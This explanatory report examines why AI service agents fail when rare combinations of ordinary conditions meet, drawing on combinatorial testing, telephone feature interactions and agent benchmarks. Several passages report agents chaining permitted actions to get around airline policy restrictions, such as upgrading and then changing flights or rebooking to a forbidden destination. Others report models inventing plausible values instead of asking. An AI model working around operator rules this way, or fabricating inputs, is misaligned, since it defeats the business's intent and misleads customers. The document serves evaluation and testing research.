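# Rare Combinations of Ordinary Conditions as a Source of AI Agent Failures

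## Common conditions, rare combinations, and why they cannot all be tested

Software that handles each feature of a request correctly can still fail when several of those features occur together. Engineers have long known this problem in ordinary programs, and it now affects AI agents too. An agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) reads requests, consults a written policy and acts by calling software tools. Agents are commonly used in customer service, where, according to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), they have to get the facts from the customer, follow the business rules and update the company's records before committing the company to anything.

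*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online store of this kind, with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools. To accept a return, the agent looks up the order and checks that its status is "delivered". It asks the customer to confirm the order, the items and the refund method, which must be the original payment method or an existing gift card. Then it calls a tool that records the return. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the airline tasks from the same benchmark. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation for all of them.

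### A return request with four conditions

A store might price its goods in euros and let an agent handle returns. Four features of a return request can vary, and each has three possible settings.

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Shipment | one parcel; split, all delivered; split, one parcel in transit |
| Currency | euros; dollars; yen |
| Promotion | none; running; expired |
| Payment | card; gift card; both |

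A *condition* is a feature of a request that can vary, such as the currency. A *value* is a setting the condition can take, such as yen. A *combination* is a set of values of different conditions that occur in the same request. Dollars with an expired promotion is a pair, or 2-way combination, and adding a split shipment makes it a triple, or 3-way combination. "Expired" means the customer bought at a discount that the store has since ended.

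All twelve values are ordinary, and an agent might handle each of them well. But suppose it converts an item's price at the exchange rate on the day of purchase and the discount at the rate on the day of return. The refund is correct for a euro order, which needs no conversion, and for a dollar order without a promotion, which has no discount. It is wrong only when an order has both a foreign currency and a promotion. This is an *interaction failure*, a failure that appears only when two or more particular values occur together. If the agent made the same mistake only when refunding one parcel of a split order, the failure would require three values.

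The term "rare combinations" comes from software testing. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes programs that run for months without trouble and then break when usage jumps. One explanation it gives is that new customers bring account records with an "oddball combination of values" that the program has never processed. Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy* cites two similar failures in cars. In one, the camera missed a white truck against a bright sky, although white trucks and bright skies are both common. In the other, the sensors missed street signs and pedestrians because of rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun.

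### How rare one combination is

Suppose that 10% of the store's returns concern a split order with everything delivered, 8% are in dollars and 5% involve an expired promotion. If the three values occur independently of one another, the share of returns with all three is the product of the separate shares:

0.10 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.0004, or 1 return in 2,500.

A store with 100,000 returns a year will receive about 40 with this combination. That is enough to cause wrong refunds regularly, but a test set can easily contain none. If the team tests its agent on 200 past returns drawn at random, each has a 99.96% chance of not having the combination, so the chance that none of the 200 has it is 0.9996 to the power of 200, or about 92%. For a 95% chance of including at least one example, the team would need about 7,500 returns.

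The gap is also hard to notice. Those 200 returns would contain about 20 split orders, 16 dollar orders and 10 expired promotions, so a report listing results by condition would show a reasonable number of cases for each. The arithmetic also fits the pattern Kuhn and colleagues describe. A store with 500 returns a month waits five months, on average, for its first case of the triple. At 50,000 returns a month, it averages 20 cases in the same month, with no change to the agent.

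Real conditions are seldom independent. For example, foreign orders may ship from several warehouses and so arrive in separate parcels more often. The share of orders that meet all three conditions is therefore the share of dollar orders, times the share of *dollar orders* that are split, times the share of *split dollar orders* that carry an expired promotion. The table keeps the overall shares at 10%, 8% and 5% and changes only how the conditions relate.

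| Relation between the conditions | Frequency of the triple | Cases in 100,000 returns | Chance that 200 random returns miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 in 2,500 | 40 | 92% |
| 30% of dollar orders are split; promotions independent | 1 in 833 | 120 | 79% |
| 1% of dollar orders have an expired promotion; splits independent | 1 in 12,500 | 8 | 98% |

The possible range is wider still, from 0% to 5% of returns. The triple would never occur if the store never ran a promotion in dollars, and it would reach 5% if every return with an expired promotion were also a split dollar order. A team can therefore infer very little about how often the values occur together from how often each one occurs, so it has to count the combinations in its logs.

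*ATOD* (2026), a benchmark for dialogue systems that pursue several goals in one conversation, shows how unevenly goals can combine. It was built from a research collection of 10,739 dialogues with an average of 3.9 user goals each, drawn from 52 different goals. Fifty-two goals can form 1,326 pairs, and the dialogues contain roughly 60,000 occurrences of pairs, or about 45 for every possible pair. Yet only 396 different pairs occurred. Some goals appeared alongside 29 others and some alongside only two. Part of this unevenness must come from goals that are rare in themselves, and a research collection may not reflect the mix of requests a real shop receives.

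Some test generators try to account for this. *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) has a language model score every pair of policy rules from 1 to 10 for how likely the two are to come up in the same conversation. The generator picks a starting rule at random and moves from rule to rule, favouring pairs with high scores, until it has enough rules for one test. This yields more natural requests than drawing the rules independently would. But the scores are a model's estimates, not counts from real traffic, and favouring likely pairs produces few unlikely ones.

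### Why rare combinations matter together

A combination that occurs in only 1 return in 2,500 matters because there are many such combinations. If a larger business's requests have 20 independent conditions, each with one unusual value that turns up 5% of the time, any given set of three unusual values appears in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of requests, or 1 in 8,000. But 20 conditions contain 1,140 different sets of three, and a request is unusual if it has the unusual values for any one of them.

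About 35.8% of requests carry no unusual value, 37.7% carry one and 18.9% carry two. The remaining 7.5% or so, about 7,500 requests in every 100,000, carry three or more, although each particular triple appears in only 12 or 13 of them.

Suppose the agent mishandles just 11 of the 1,140 triples, about 1%. Together they would cause up to 137 requests in 100,000 to fail, or slightly fewer because one request can contain two of them. A team that investigates one complaint and fixes how the agent handles the triple behind it would prevent only about a dozen of those failures. Random testing helps little, because 200 requests sampled from the traffic would contain, on average, only 28 of the 1,140 triples.

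Suppose a tenth of the customers are unusual in most respects (for example, they live abroad, order in bulk and pay in instalments), so that each unusual value appears in 23% of their requests and 3% of everyone else's, still averaging 5% overall. This correlation raises the share of requests with three or more unusual values from 7.5% to 10.6%, and among that tenth of customers the share is 87%. An agent with a low overall error rate could therefore be failing the same people repeatedly.

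### How the number of combinations grows

Rarity alone does not prevent testing, because a tester can write a rare request instead of waiting for a customer to make it. For example, a tester can write a request to return half of a split dollar order bought in last month's sale. A team could write every combination of the store's four conditions. Shipment, currency, promotion and payment have three values each, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 requests. At one minute per test, they would take 81 minutes.

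In general, if the conditions have v₁, v₂, … and vₙ values, the number of complete combinations is the product

N = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ,

or vⁿ when all n conditions have v values each. Every added condition multiplies the total. A real store would soon want to add the country of delivery, the type of product, the days since delivery, the state of the item, the customer's membership tier, the reason for the return, the seller and the number of items. That makes twelve conditions. With four values each, they give 4¹², or 16.8 million combinations, and one-minute tests of them all would take 32 years.

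Ordinary software reaches such numbers just as quickly. Kuhn and colleagues counted 172,800 configurations for nine Android phone settings with three to five values each. Testing a single app in every configuration, at 15 minutes each, would take one person about 24 years. A panel of 34 on-off switches has 17 billion possible configurations. In an earlier article, also called *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) described a control system with 20 sensors of ten values each. It has 10²⁰ possible inputs, which they estimated would take billions of years to test.

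Running a thousand tests in parallel would cut the store's 32 years to 12 days, but the bill would stay the same. Yao and colleagues paid about $0.61 per test conversation in 2024, counting both the agent and the simulated customer. At that price, 16.8 million conversations cost more than $10 million. Cheaper models lower this figure, but somebody also has to work out the correct refund for each of the 16.8 million requests. Adding one more condition with four values would quadruple the testing time, the cost and the number of refunds to work out.

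Researchers on self-driving cars have separate names for the two difficulties. The "curse of dimensionality" is the explosive growth in the number of possible situations as variables are added. The "curse of rarity", a term from *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), means that some events are so infrequent that most of the available data contain almost no information about them, which often dramatically increases the amount of data needed. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) argues that the safety evaluation of such vehicles faces both problems at once. A store with twelve conditions faces them on a smaller scale, because its logs contain too few of the rare cases and there are too many possible cases to write a test for each.

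There are far fewer small combinations of conditions than complete requests. According to a formula from NIST, n conditions with v values each give vᵗ × C(n, t) combinations of t values, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t conditions out of n. Twelve conditions with four values each give 1,056 pairs and 14,080 triples, compared with 16.8 million complete requests. Pairwise testing takes advantage of this difference by including every pair of values in at least one test. It works as well as it does because most known software failures need only one or two conditions.

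### What enlarges the space, and what shrinks it

For an agent, even 16.8 million is an undercount, because the wording of a request acts as a further condition, one with no fixed list of values. A conventional returns form receives "dollars" and "expired" as fixed entries, but an agent receives a message that customers can phrase in any number of ways. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the input space of such systems open and unbounded. They note that people make typos, write in dialect, get angry or leave out what they take for granted, and that the effects of several such oddities together can multiply quickly. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning, many models did noticeably better or worse depending on the wording, and the newest ones had generally improved only modestly.

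The order of events creates more cases to test. For example, a customer might return a split order, priced in dollars, whose promotion has expired. The end of the promotion, the arrival of the last parcel and the replacement of the customer's payment card can occur in six different sequences, some of which may require different refunds. Kuhn therefore argues that tests of autonomous systems must cover sequences as well as combinations of inputs. The order of the agent's own actions can also vary. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents given the same task several times chose similar kinds of actions but took them in different orders. A tester cannot control this variation by specifying the request more exactly.

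Account history matters because the correct answer to a request can depend on an earlier one. In Yao and colleagues' store, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so two identical-looking requests can require opposite decisions. Earlier turns of the conversation can have a similar effect because many of these systems keep a memory, which Ma and colleagues found can carry behaviour over from one turn to the next. With five wordings, six orders of events and three kinds of account history, a single row of the store's table becomes 90 tests, more than the 81 rows in the whole table.

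Some combinations cannot occur. A *constraint* specifies values that cannot appear together in a test. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of an application for three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases, which makes 72 platforms. Internet Explorer does not exist for two of the operating systems, so only 48 of these platforms are possible. Likewise, if the store offered no promotions on yen orders, 18 of its 81 combinations would disappear, leaving 63.

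Constraints rule out more combinations when they link the conditions more tightly. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) includes a model of JHipster, a tool for generating web applications, with 45 on-off variables. Without constraints, these would allow about 35 trillion configurations. The constraints leave about 26,000, which would take 18 days to test at one minute each. The features of a return mostly lack the strong dependencies found among a program's options, since the warehouse decides how an order ships, the customer decides how to pay, and a promotion ends on a set date. With twelve conditions that each have four values, a constraint that rules out one pair of values removes a sixteenth of the combinations. Six such constraints, each on a separate pair of conditions, leave 11.4 million combinations, which would take nearly 22 years to test.

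Designers of agent benchmarks also cannot test every combination. For *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built telephone-support tasks by combining small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode. They sorted the faults into 15 groups, with mutually exclusive faults in the same group, and used at most one fault from each group in a task. This still produced 2,285 tasks, of which they kept 114 for the benchmark.

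Combinations that the policy rules out can still occur, so they also belong among the tests. Under the rules of the simulated store, an order qualifies for return only once its status is "delivered", so a tester might leave out every return request for a parcel still in transit. Customers will make such requests anyway, and the agent has to give them the right answer.

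## Where business rules and tools give no clear answer for a combination

An agent can give the right answer only if the company has decided what that answer is. Companies have usually done this for common requests, but their policies may not specify what to do for a rare combination. An agent can then issue a wrong refund without making any of the errors that language models are prone to. Such failures have four main causes.

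In the simplest case, the policy has no rule for what happens when two conditions meet. Suppose a store accepts returns "within 30 days of delivery", which is clear for an order that ships in one box. A split order arrives in two parcels, on 1 March and 12 March, and the customer asks for a return on 5 April. If the agent counts from the first parcel, the return window closed on 31 March. If it counts from the last, the window stays open until 11 April. The agent could also count from the arrival of the parcel that held the item, in which case the answer depends on which item the customer sends back.

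Two rules can also conflict without the policy specifying which takes precedence. The store might promise to refund whatever the customer paid for an item, but discount only orders above a minimum value. If a return takes the order below the minimum, the agent cannot follow both rules. It must either keep the discount on the items the customer keeps or remove it.

Compatible rules can give different results depending on the order in which they are applied. For example, a store might give members 10% off and take €20 off every order of €100 or more. If a member buys goods for €105 and the store deducts the 10% first, the member pays €94.50, because the total is now too low for the €20 discount. If the store deducts the €20 first, the member pays €76.50. Both prices are consistent with a policy that doesn't say which discount comes first.

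A tool or database may accept a combination it should reject. If the database marks a split order as "delivered" when the first parcel arrives, and the returns tool checks only that status, an agent can refund an item that is still on its way to the customer.

### One refund, six amounts

A customer who pays in dollars orders three items with list prices of €40, €40 and €20. The €100 total earns a €20 discount, so the store charges $88 (€80 at $1.10 per euro). After the promotion ends, the customer returns one of the €40 items on a day when the rate is $1.20. The store could value the item in three ways and convert the result at either rate.

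| Value of the returned item | Euros | At the purchase rate | At the return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | €40 | $44.00 | $48.00 |
| Its share of the price paid (40% of €80) | €32 | $35.20 | $38.40 |
| Price paid, less the undiscounted price of the items kept (€80 − €60) | €20 | $22.00 | $24.00 |

The largest refund is more than twice the smallest, and a reasonable person could defend any of the six. Refunding the list price is easy to explain, but it lets the customer keep the whole discount. A customer who returned both €40 items at the later rate would receive $96 after paying $88, and would still have the third item. A tool that compares each refund separately with the original $88 would accept both refunds.

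Withdrawing the discount stops customers from adding an item to reach €100 and then returning it. But it can seem harsh, because a customer who returned only the €20 item would get no refund, since the two remaining items cost €80 without the discount. The proportional refund avoids both problems, but it leaves a €12 discount on €60 worth of goods, which is too small an order to qualify. Using the exchange rate from the purchase date gives customers back the dollars they spent, while using the rate from the return date gives them dollars worth the same number of euros.

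The correct refund becomes more ambiguous as more conditions combine. For a euro order without a promotion, every method gives €40. A promotion alone produces three possible amounts and a foreign currency alone produces two, so together they produce six. If the customer paid partly by card and partly by gift card, the agent must also decide how to divide the refund between them.

The agent in the earlier example converted the price at the purchase rate and the discount at the return rate, so it would refund $44.00 minus $9.60, or $34.40, which is wrong on any reading of the policy. A better model might avoid that mistake, but it could not work out from the policy which of the six amounts the store wants.

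### The same problem in telephone networks

Telephone companies had similar trouble with features such as call waiting and call forwarding, which developers usually built and tested in isolation. A *feature interaction* occurs when one feature changes the behaviour of another. According to Zave, in *About Feature Interaction*, people in the field have recognised the problem as important since the early 1980s. Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, called it a major roadblock to introducing new features. They sorted examples by cause, because problems with the same cause may have the same solution.

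Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, describe the classic conflict between two phone features. A customer has call waiting, which announces a second call during a conversation, and call forwarding, which redirects calls when the line is busy. When a second call arrives while the customer is talking, the network can announce it or forward it, but either choice makes the other feature fail. Each feature works as designed on its own.

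Other clashes resemble the failures that involve the order of rules or a permissive tool. *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions* (Au and Atlee, 1997) models each customer's features as a stack in which the top feature receives every signal first. Automatic callback, for example, starts when a caller gets a busy signal and reconnects the caller once the line is free. If the other person has call waiting, that feature acts first and prevents the busy signal, so the caller cannot use automatic callback. Call screening blocks calls to forbidden numbers but checks only the number dialled, so a caller can still reach a forbidden number by dialling a permitted one that forwards calls to it.

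The number of features made such clashes hard to find. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), from Bell Labs, suggested working out how a new feature should interact with each existing one. But 200 features form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples. Bredereke wrote in *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements* (2004) that there were already hundreds of features, too many for anyone to check all the combinations. Automated analysis helped only in part. Au and Atlee detected 11 of the 23 interactions in Cameron and colleagues' benchmark with their tools, and hoped to raise that to 15.

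Engineers often settled a clash by choosing an outcome and building it into the system. Bredereke describes a calling card that let customers press "#" to end one call and start another, but a voice-mail service needed the same key to continue. Bell, the telephone company, then made customers hold the key for at least two seconds to end a call and start another. Avaya's *Interactions for Call Waiting Termination* (2012), a page from a telephone-system manual, lists the features that make the system refuse call waiting, including automatic callback. Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) describes a more general method, which gives every feature for busy lines a priority and applies only the active feature with the highest priority.

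A priority is useful only if somebody knows what the customer wants. In one of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on holiday and Bob is her secretary, her calls should follow him to Carol's phone. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, her calls should stay at his phone, because Carol is Bob's secretary. The forwarding settings are the same in both cases, so analyzing the features cannot show which result is correct.

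### Gaps in an airline's policy

A telephone switch applies the same priority every time, but an agent interprets a written policy again in each conversation and may resolve the same gap differently. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, measured this on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench. Without looking at any test results, Cao first checked every clause of the two policies for "loopholes", which are points where a competent agent could justify more than one action. The audit found 15 in the airline policy and 2 in the retail policy.

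Cao then analysed 1,968 runs, in which three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) attempted 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times each. Five of the loopholes affected seven airline tasks, and none affected a retail task. The models succeeded in 37% of runs on the seven tasks and 51% on the other airline tasks. GPT-5 had the largest gap, succeeding in 32% of runs on the seven tasks and 64.5% on the others, while the other two models' success rates were each about five percentage points lower on the seven tasks. Results also varied more between a model's repeated attempts at the seven tasks.

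These averages probably overstate the effect. Cao confirmed loopholes only on tasks that at least one run had failed, so a task that every model always passed could not count as affected. Some failures also had nothing to do with the policy. Seven of Kimi's eight runs on two of the tasks ended early because of tool errors or missing data.

The individual cases are more convincing. In one, customers cannot change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but they can change the cabin on any booking, including basic economy, "without changing the flights". An agent could therefore upgrade the ticket to economy and then change the flights, since the ticket is no longer basic economy. The policy does not specify whether the restriction still applies after the upgrade. The benchmark's answer key required the upgrade and flight change in one task and a refusal in another. Kimi argued in the first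 task that the restriction still applied, but tried the upgrade in one run of the second.

Cancelling a trip and booking a new one raises the same problem. The policy forbids changing a booking's destination but has no rule about reaching the same result through two permitted actions. When a customer with a basic economy ticket asked for a different destination, GPT-5 made a separate booking in two of its four runs. Both counted as failures because the answer key required it to refuse and transfer the customer to a human. As with the forwarded telephone call, each step passes its own check, but together they produce an outcome that the rule apparently exists to prevent.

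Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used both sequences on the same benchmark in 2025. Anthropic's technical report on the model described them as loopholes that conflicted with the policy's apparent intent, but its public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, praised the upgrade as an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution. According to the technical report, the behaviour disappeared once the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a changed flight.

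Unclear tasks can also hide differences between models. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the loopholes and other faults in the tasks and grading, Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet scored 77.4%.

### Why the retail tasks escaped

The retail policy has gaps too. For example, it allows an agent to use the tools for modifying or exchanging items only once per order, but doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. However, modifying an order changes its status, and the tools then reject further changes, so the agent can't act on either reading. Airline bookings keep their status after a change, so sequences such as upgrading and then changing flights are possible. The airline policy also warns that the software does not check whether a customer qualifies for a cancellation or compensation.

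| Cao's comparison | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes in the policy | 15 | 2 |
| Conditional ("if") clauses | 24 | 13 |
| Validation checks in the tools | 18 | 32 |
| Statuses that block further action | 1 | 4 |
| Tasks affected | 7 | 0 |

Cao argues that gaps become harmful when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce. This fits the evidence, but the airline has both the more complicated policy and the weaker checks, so comparing the two businesses can't show which of these causes the harm. If Cao is right, a store could prevent some failures by enforcing more of its rules in code, even where the written policy remains vague.

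Retail tools do not resolve every unclear case, however. In one retail task, a customer who received a broken chair wants the same model as a replacement. The policy allows exchanges only for a different version of a product, such as another colour. The correct outcome in the answer key is nevertheless an exchange for an identical chair, and the tool accepts it. Cao did not count identical exchanges as a genuine ambiguity. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) treated the case as a missing exception to the rule.

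### How much correcting the rules helps

Choi and colleagues examined tasks that four leading models consistently failed and looked for differences between the written policy and the behaviour in the answer key. They found missing exceptions and wording that was too narrow. For example, the policy says insurance covers cancellations for "health or weather reasons", but other reasons also count under the answer key. They also found conditions that the policy had wrongly combined. The airline offers a certificate to eligible customers who complain about a delay and want to change or cancel their booking, but Choi and colleagues took the intended rule to be that the delay alone justifies compensation.

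They then wrote 30 variations on ten affected tasks. Some were simpler than the original, some changed the customer or product, and some added complications. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 66% of attempts at the original airline tasks but only 1% of attempts at the airline variations. It could evidently use the tools, but it failed because it followed the policy as written.

The PolicyBank system keeps notes on how to interpret the rules for each tool. After every task, a second model reviews the conversation and a tester's feedback, and adds or revises a note if necessary. With these notes, success on the airline variations rose from 1% to 74%. A precise correction written by a person raised it from 1% to 90%, so PolicyBank achieved about 82% of that improvement. When the tester's feedback was only "pass" or "fail", without an explanation of what should have happened, success reached 31%.

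The agent was also much more dependable with the human correction, succeeding in all four attempts at a task 87% of the time, compared with 48% with PolicyBank. One reason may be that PolicyBank can overcorrect. After learning that insurance covered more than health and weather, it allowed a voluntary cancellation that it should have refused. It distinguished voluntary reasons from unforeseen ones only after later feedback.

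All these gains depend on the tester knowing the intended rule, but the compensation clause can be read in more than one way. Nine of the 21 airline variations depend on that clause. When Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, revised the tasks in 2026, it read the clause the other way and removed the certificate from the expected answers for two customers who did not want to change or cancel. The version of the airline tasks in Princeton's *Benchmark* catalogue leaves out 24 of the original 50, including tasks whose answer keys call for certificates when the required preconditions are not met.

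Sierra's revision changed 29 of the airline tasks, including all seven that Cao had identified, but left the policy unchanged. In the two upgrade tasks, one simulated customer now has instructions to request the upgrade and the other has instructions to refuse it. Cao calls these opposite answers to the same question, which slightly overstates the conflict, because an agent should not upgrade a customer who refuses. But the policy still doesn't settle whether an agent may suggest the upgrade to a customer who has no such instructions. Cao proposes adding one sentence to the policy to forbid the agent from suggesting an upgrade as a way around the restriction unless the customer asks for it.

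The airline would have to choose between the two readings of the compensation rule before clearer wording could help. An agent that had learned Choi and colleagues' version perfectly would fail Sierra's revised tasks.

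## Why language models lose accuracy when familiar conditions occur together

An agent can also get a combination wrong even when the policy is clear and the tools work. Some of these failures are expected because each condition adds its own chance of a mistake. Only a failure rate higher than these separate chances would produce suggests that the conditions interact.

### The independence baseline

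Suppose a store tests its agent on returns with one unusual condition each. The agent is right 95% of the time on split orders, 95% on dollar orders and 95% on expired promotions. If each condition causes errors separately, its success rate on returns with all three should be

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857, or about 86%.

This is the *independence baseline*. In general, if an agent's success rates on n single conditions are p₁, p₂, … and pₙ, the baseline for the combination is

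B = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

A score of 86% on the triple is therefore not evidence of an interaction. A score of 70% would mean about 16 more failures per 100 returns than expected from the separate error rates.

If the three kinds of error never affected the same return, 15% of returns would fail and the agent would score 85%. If they always affected the same returns, only 5% would fail and it would score 95%. It could not score higher, because an agent can't solve several problems in the same run more often than it solves any one of them, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves for pairs of problems. So a true success rate below 85% would mean that the combination adds errors of its own, whether or not the three kinds of error are independent.

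Some of these errors involve rules that single-condition tests never cover. For example, the compensation rule in the airline policy that Cao examined also depends on the customer's membership, insurance or cabin class. An agent could recognise each of these facts and still combine them incorrectly when applying the rule.

The simple product can also hide an interaction. Suppose the agent fails 3% of returns that have none of the three conditions, perhaps because it misunderstands the customer. Those failures are included in all three 5% error rates, so multiplying the three success rates counts them three times. Counting them once gives an expected success rate of 0.97 × (0.95 ÷ 0.97)³, or about 91%. An agent that scores 86% when all three conditions occur together would then be doing worse than expected, even though its score matches the simple product.

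### Web pages built from familiar parts

CompWoB, a benchmark by Furuta and colleagues, joins simple web tasks into larger ones. Li, Liu and colleagues extended it into CompWoB+ in *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026). They chose from ten basic tasks, such as clicking a button, logging in or reading a table, and put three to eight on each page. On one page, the agent must copy a country from a table into a text field, click "Download" and select a radio button. For each number of basic tasks per page, they made ten combinations with ten random variations of each, giving 100 larger tasks.

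| Success rate | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Three components, measured | 85% | 97% |
| Eight components, predicted if independent | 65% | 92% |
| Eight components, measured | 19% | 46% |
| Eight components, after splitting the page | 61% | 88% |

The prediction treats the cube root of the three-component success rate as the success rate for one component, then raises it to the eighth power to get the rate for eight components. For Qwen3-8B, this gives 0.85^(8/3), or 65%. Both models scored 46 percentage points below their predicted rates. From three components to eight, the implied error rate per component rose from about 5% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 1% to 9% for GPT-4o-mini.

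This extrapolates from pages with three components instead of from each component alone, and it assumes that the ten basic tasks are about equally hard. If Qwen3-8B failed half the time on one task and never on the others, randomly chosen pages would give success rates of 85% with three components and 60% with eight, even if the components did not interact. That 60% is still far above 19%, but with only ten combinations of each size, an unlucky selection could account for more of the difference.

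Li and colleagues recovered most of the loss by having the model divide its goal into smaller goals and pick out the part of the page that each one needs. The model tries each part in a simulated copy, checks the result with a script and retries if necessary. It then uses the successful attempts as examples when it works on the full page. This brought both models within about four points of the independent prediction, which suggests that they could perform the individual tasks but had trouble with them on a crowded page. Some of the gain must come from the checking and retrying, however, since those would help even a model working on a single component.

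Both models are weak by current standards. Qwen3-8B is a small open model, and the version of GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024. The larger Qwen3-14B did better at every task size, but its success rate still dropped by about a quarter between seven and eight components. With splitting, it reached 78% with eight components.

### Rules dropped as instructions multiply

A model may lose accuracy because it skips some of its instructions when many apply at once. An agent might apply the exchange rate and the rule for split orders but leave out the discount.

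Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested this by giving ten models the same writing tasks with one to ten instructions, such as using a certain word or avoiding commas. A program checked whether each response followed each instruction. The models still followed most individual instructions, but the share of responses that followed all of them fell steeply, in one comparison from 57% with five instructions to 21% with ten. If the second five had been as easy as the first, the baseline for ten would have been 0.57 × 0.57, or about 33%.

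Newer models show a similar decline with longer lists. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, with 160 essays per model at each rule count. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule. Its last column is the 10-rule rate raised to the fourth power, which is the rate expected for 40 rules if they acted as four independent sets of ten.

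| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Baseline for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% | 52% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% | 12% |

The true baseline is probably higher, because five harder rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, appeared in every prompt, and the added rules only required or banned particular words. Four of the five models still fell well below this conservative figure. Qwen 27B came close to it, so its decline could be mostly an accumulation of separate errors. Gemini's result also includes a different problem. When the rules appeared as prose or in a table, it often returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

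These lists are much more demanding than a typical return, because a store's policy may contain 40 rules but only a handful apply to any one request. With ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5's results correspond to a success rate of more than 99% per rule.

An overall score can also hide interference between instructions. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that 15 models satisfied a single constraint 72% of the time on average, and eight at once 5.7% of the time. This is close to the baseline of 7.2% (0.72⁸), the rate expected if models satisfied each of the eight constraints independently 72% of the time. But with eight constraints, the success rate on each one fell to 41%. If successes at that rate were independent, models would satisfy all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The successes were evidently concentrated in certain responses, perhaps because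 strong models satisfied most constraints and weak ones satisfied few. A team should therefore calculate the baseline separately for each model, and check whether success on each condition falls when the others are present.

Some direct evidence indicates that models leave rules out instead of applying them wrongly. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews IFScale, an experiment in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. Even the best model included only 68% of the words when given all 500, and when the list was long, most errors were omissions.

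Telephone agents also skip steps. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 voice agents for a fictional bank whose policy requires them to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. When an impatient caller tried to skip the offer, the agents succeeded in 13 of 33 calls. When the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, they succeeded in 1 of 33. Lost cards and impatient customers are both familiar to banks, but the agents often omitted the step when the two occurred together. However, we can't tell how much the impatience contributed without results for the same request from a patient caller.

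### Familiar cases and early misreadings

A model might also treat an unusual request as the most similar common one. Suppose the store refunds an item's share of the price paid, converted at the exchange rate on the purchase date. The correct refund for the €40 item in the earlier example is then $35.20. An agent that handles the request as an ordinary dollar return will refund $44.00, which would be correct if the item had been bought without a promotion.

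The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a test in which users left out information that a tool needed. Models tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for the missing one, which the review attributes to their training to predict likely text. The same tendency could lead an agent to fill in an unusual return with the details of a common one. But an agent that noticed the promotion and forgot the rule would also refund $44.00, so the wrong amount alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

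An early misreading can cause further errors even if the agent reasons correctly from it. If the agent records a split order as fully delivered, it may then correctly calculate a refund for a parcel that has not arrived. Li and colleagues describe a similar failure by Qwen3-8B, which had to find a customer by phone number in a long table. It first picked a row with a different number. When it copied out the relevant part of the page, it replaced a third customer's number with the one it was looking for and clicked on that customer. After further training, the model used the page's search box instead. In another case, it mistook a link to a project's change history for plain text and reported that the task was impossible. It found the link when it worked on a smaller part of the page.

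These cases show that one misreading can cause further errors, but not how often this happens. These further errors alone do not push the success rate below the baseline, because three errors caused by one misreading in the same return make only that return fail, whereas three separate errors could make three returns fail. The success rate falls below the baseline only if the combination makes the first misreading more likely, for example because the order record is longer and contains more dates and amounts.

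Overlapping errors have the opposite effect when a company uses a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj and Singh (2026) found that agents that share a model often fail together, so multiplying their failure rates makes the backup look safer than it is. If each agent missed 5% of errors, multiplying would give a 0.25% chance that both miss the same error, but the real figure could be as high as 5%.

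### Combinations missing from the training data

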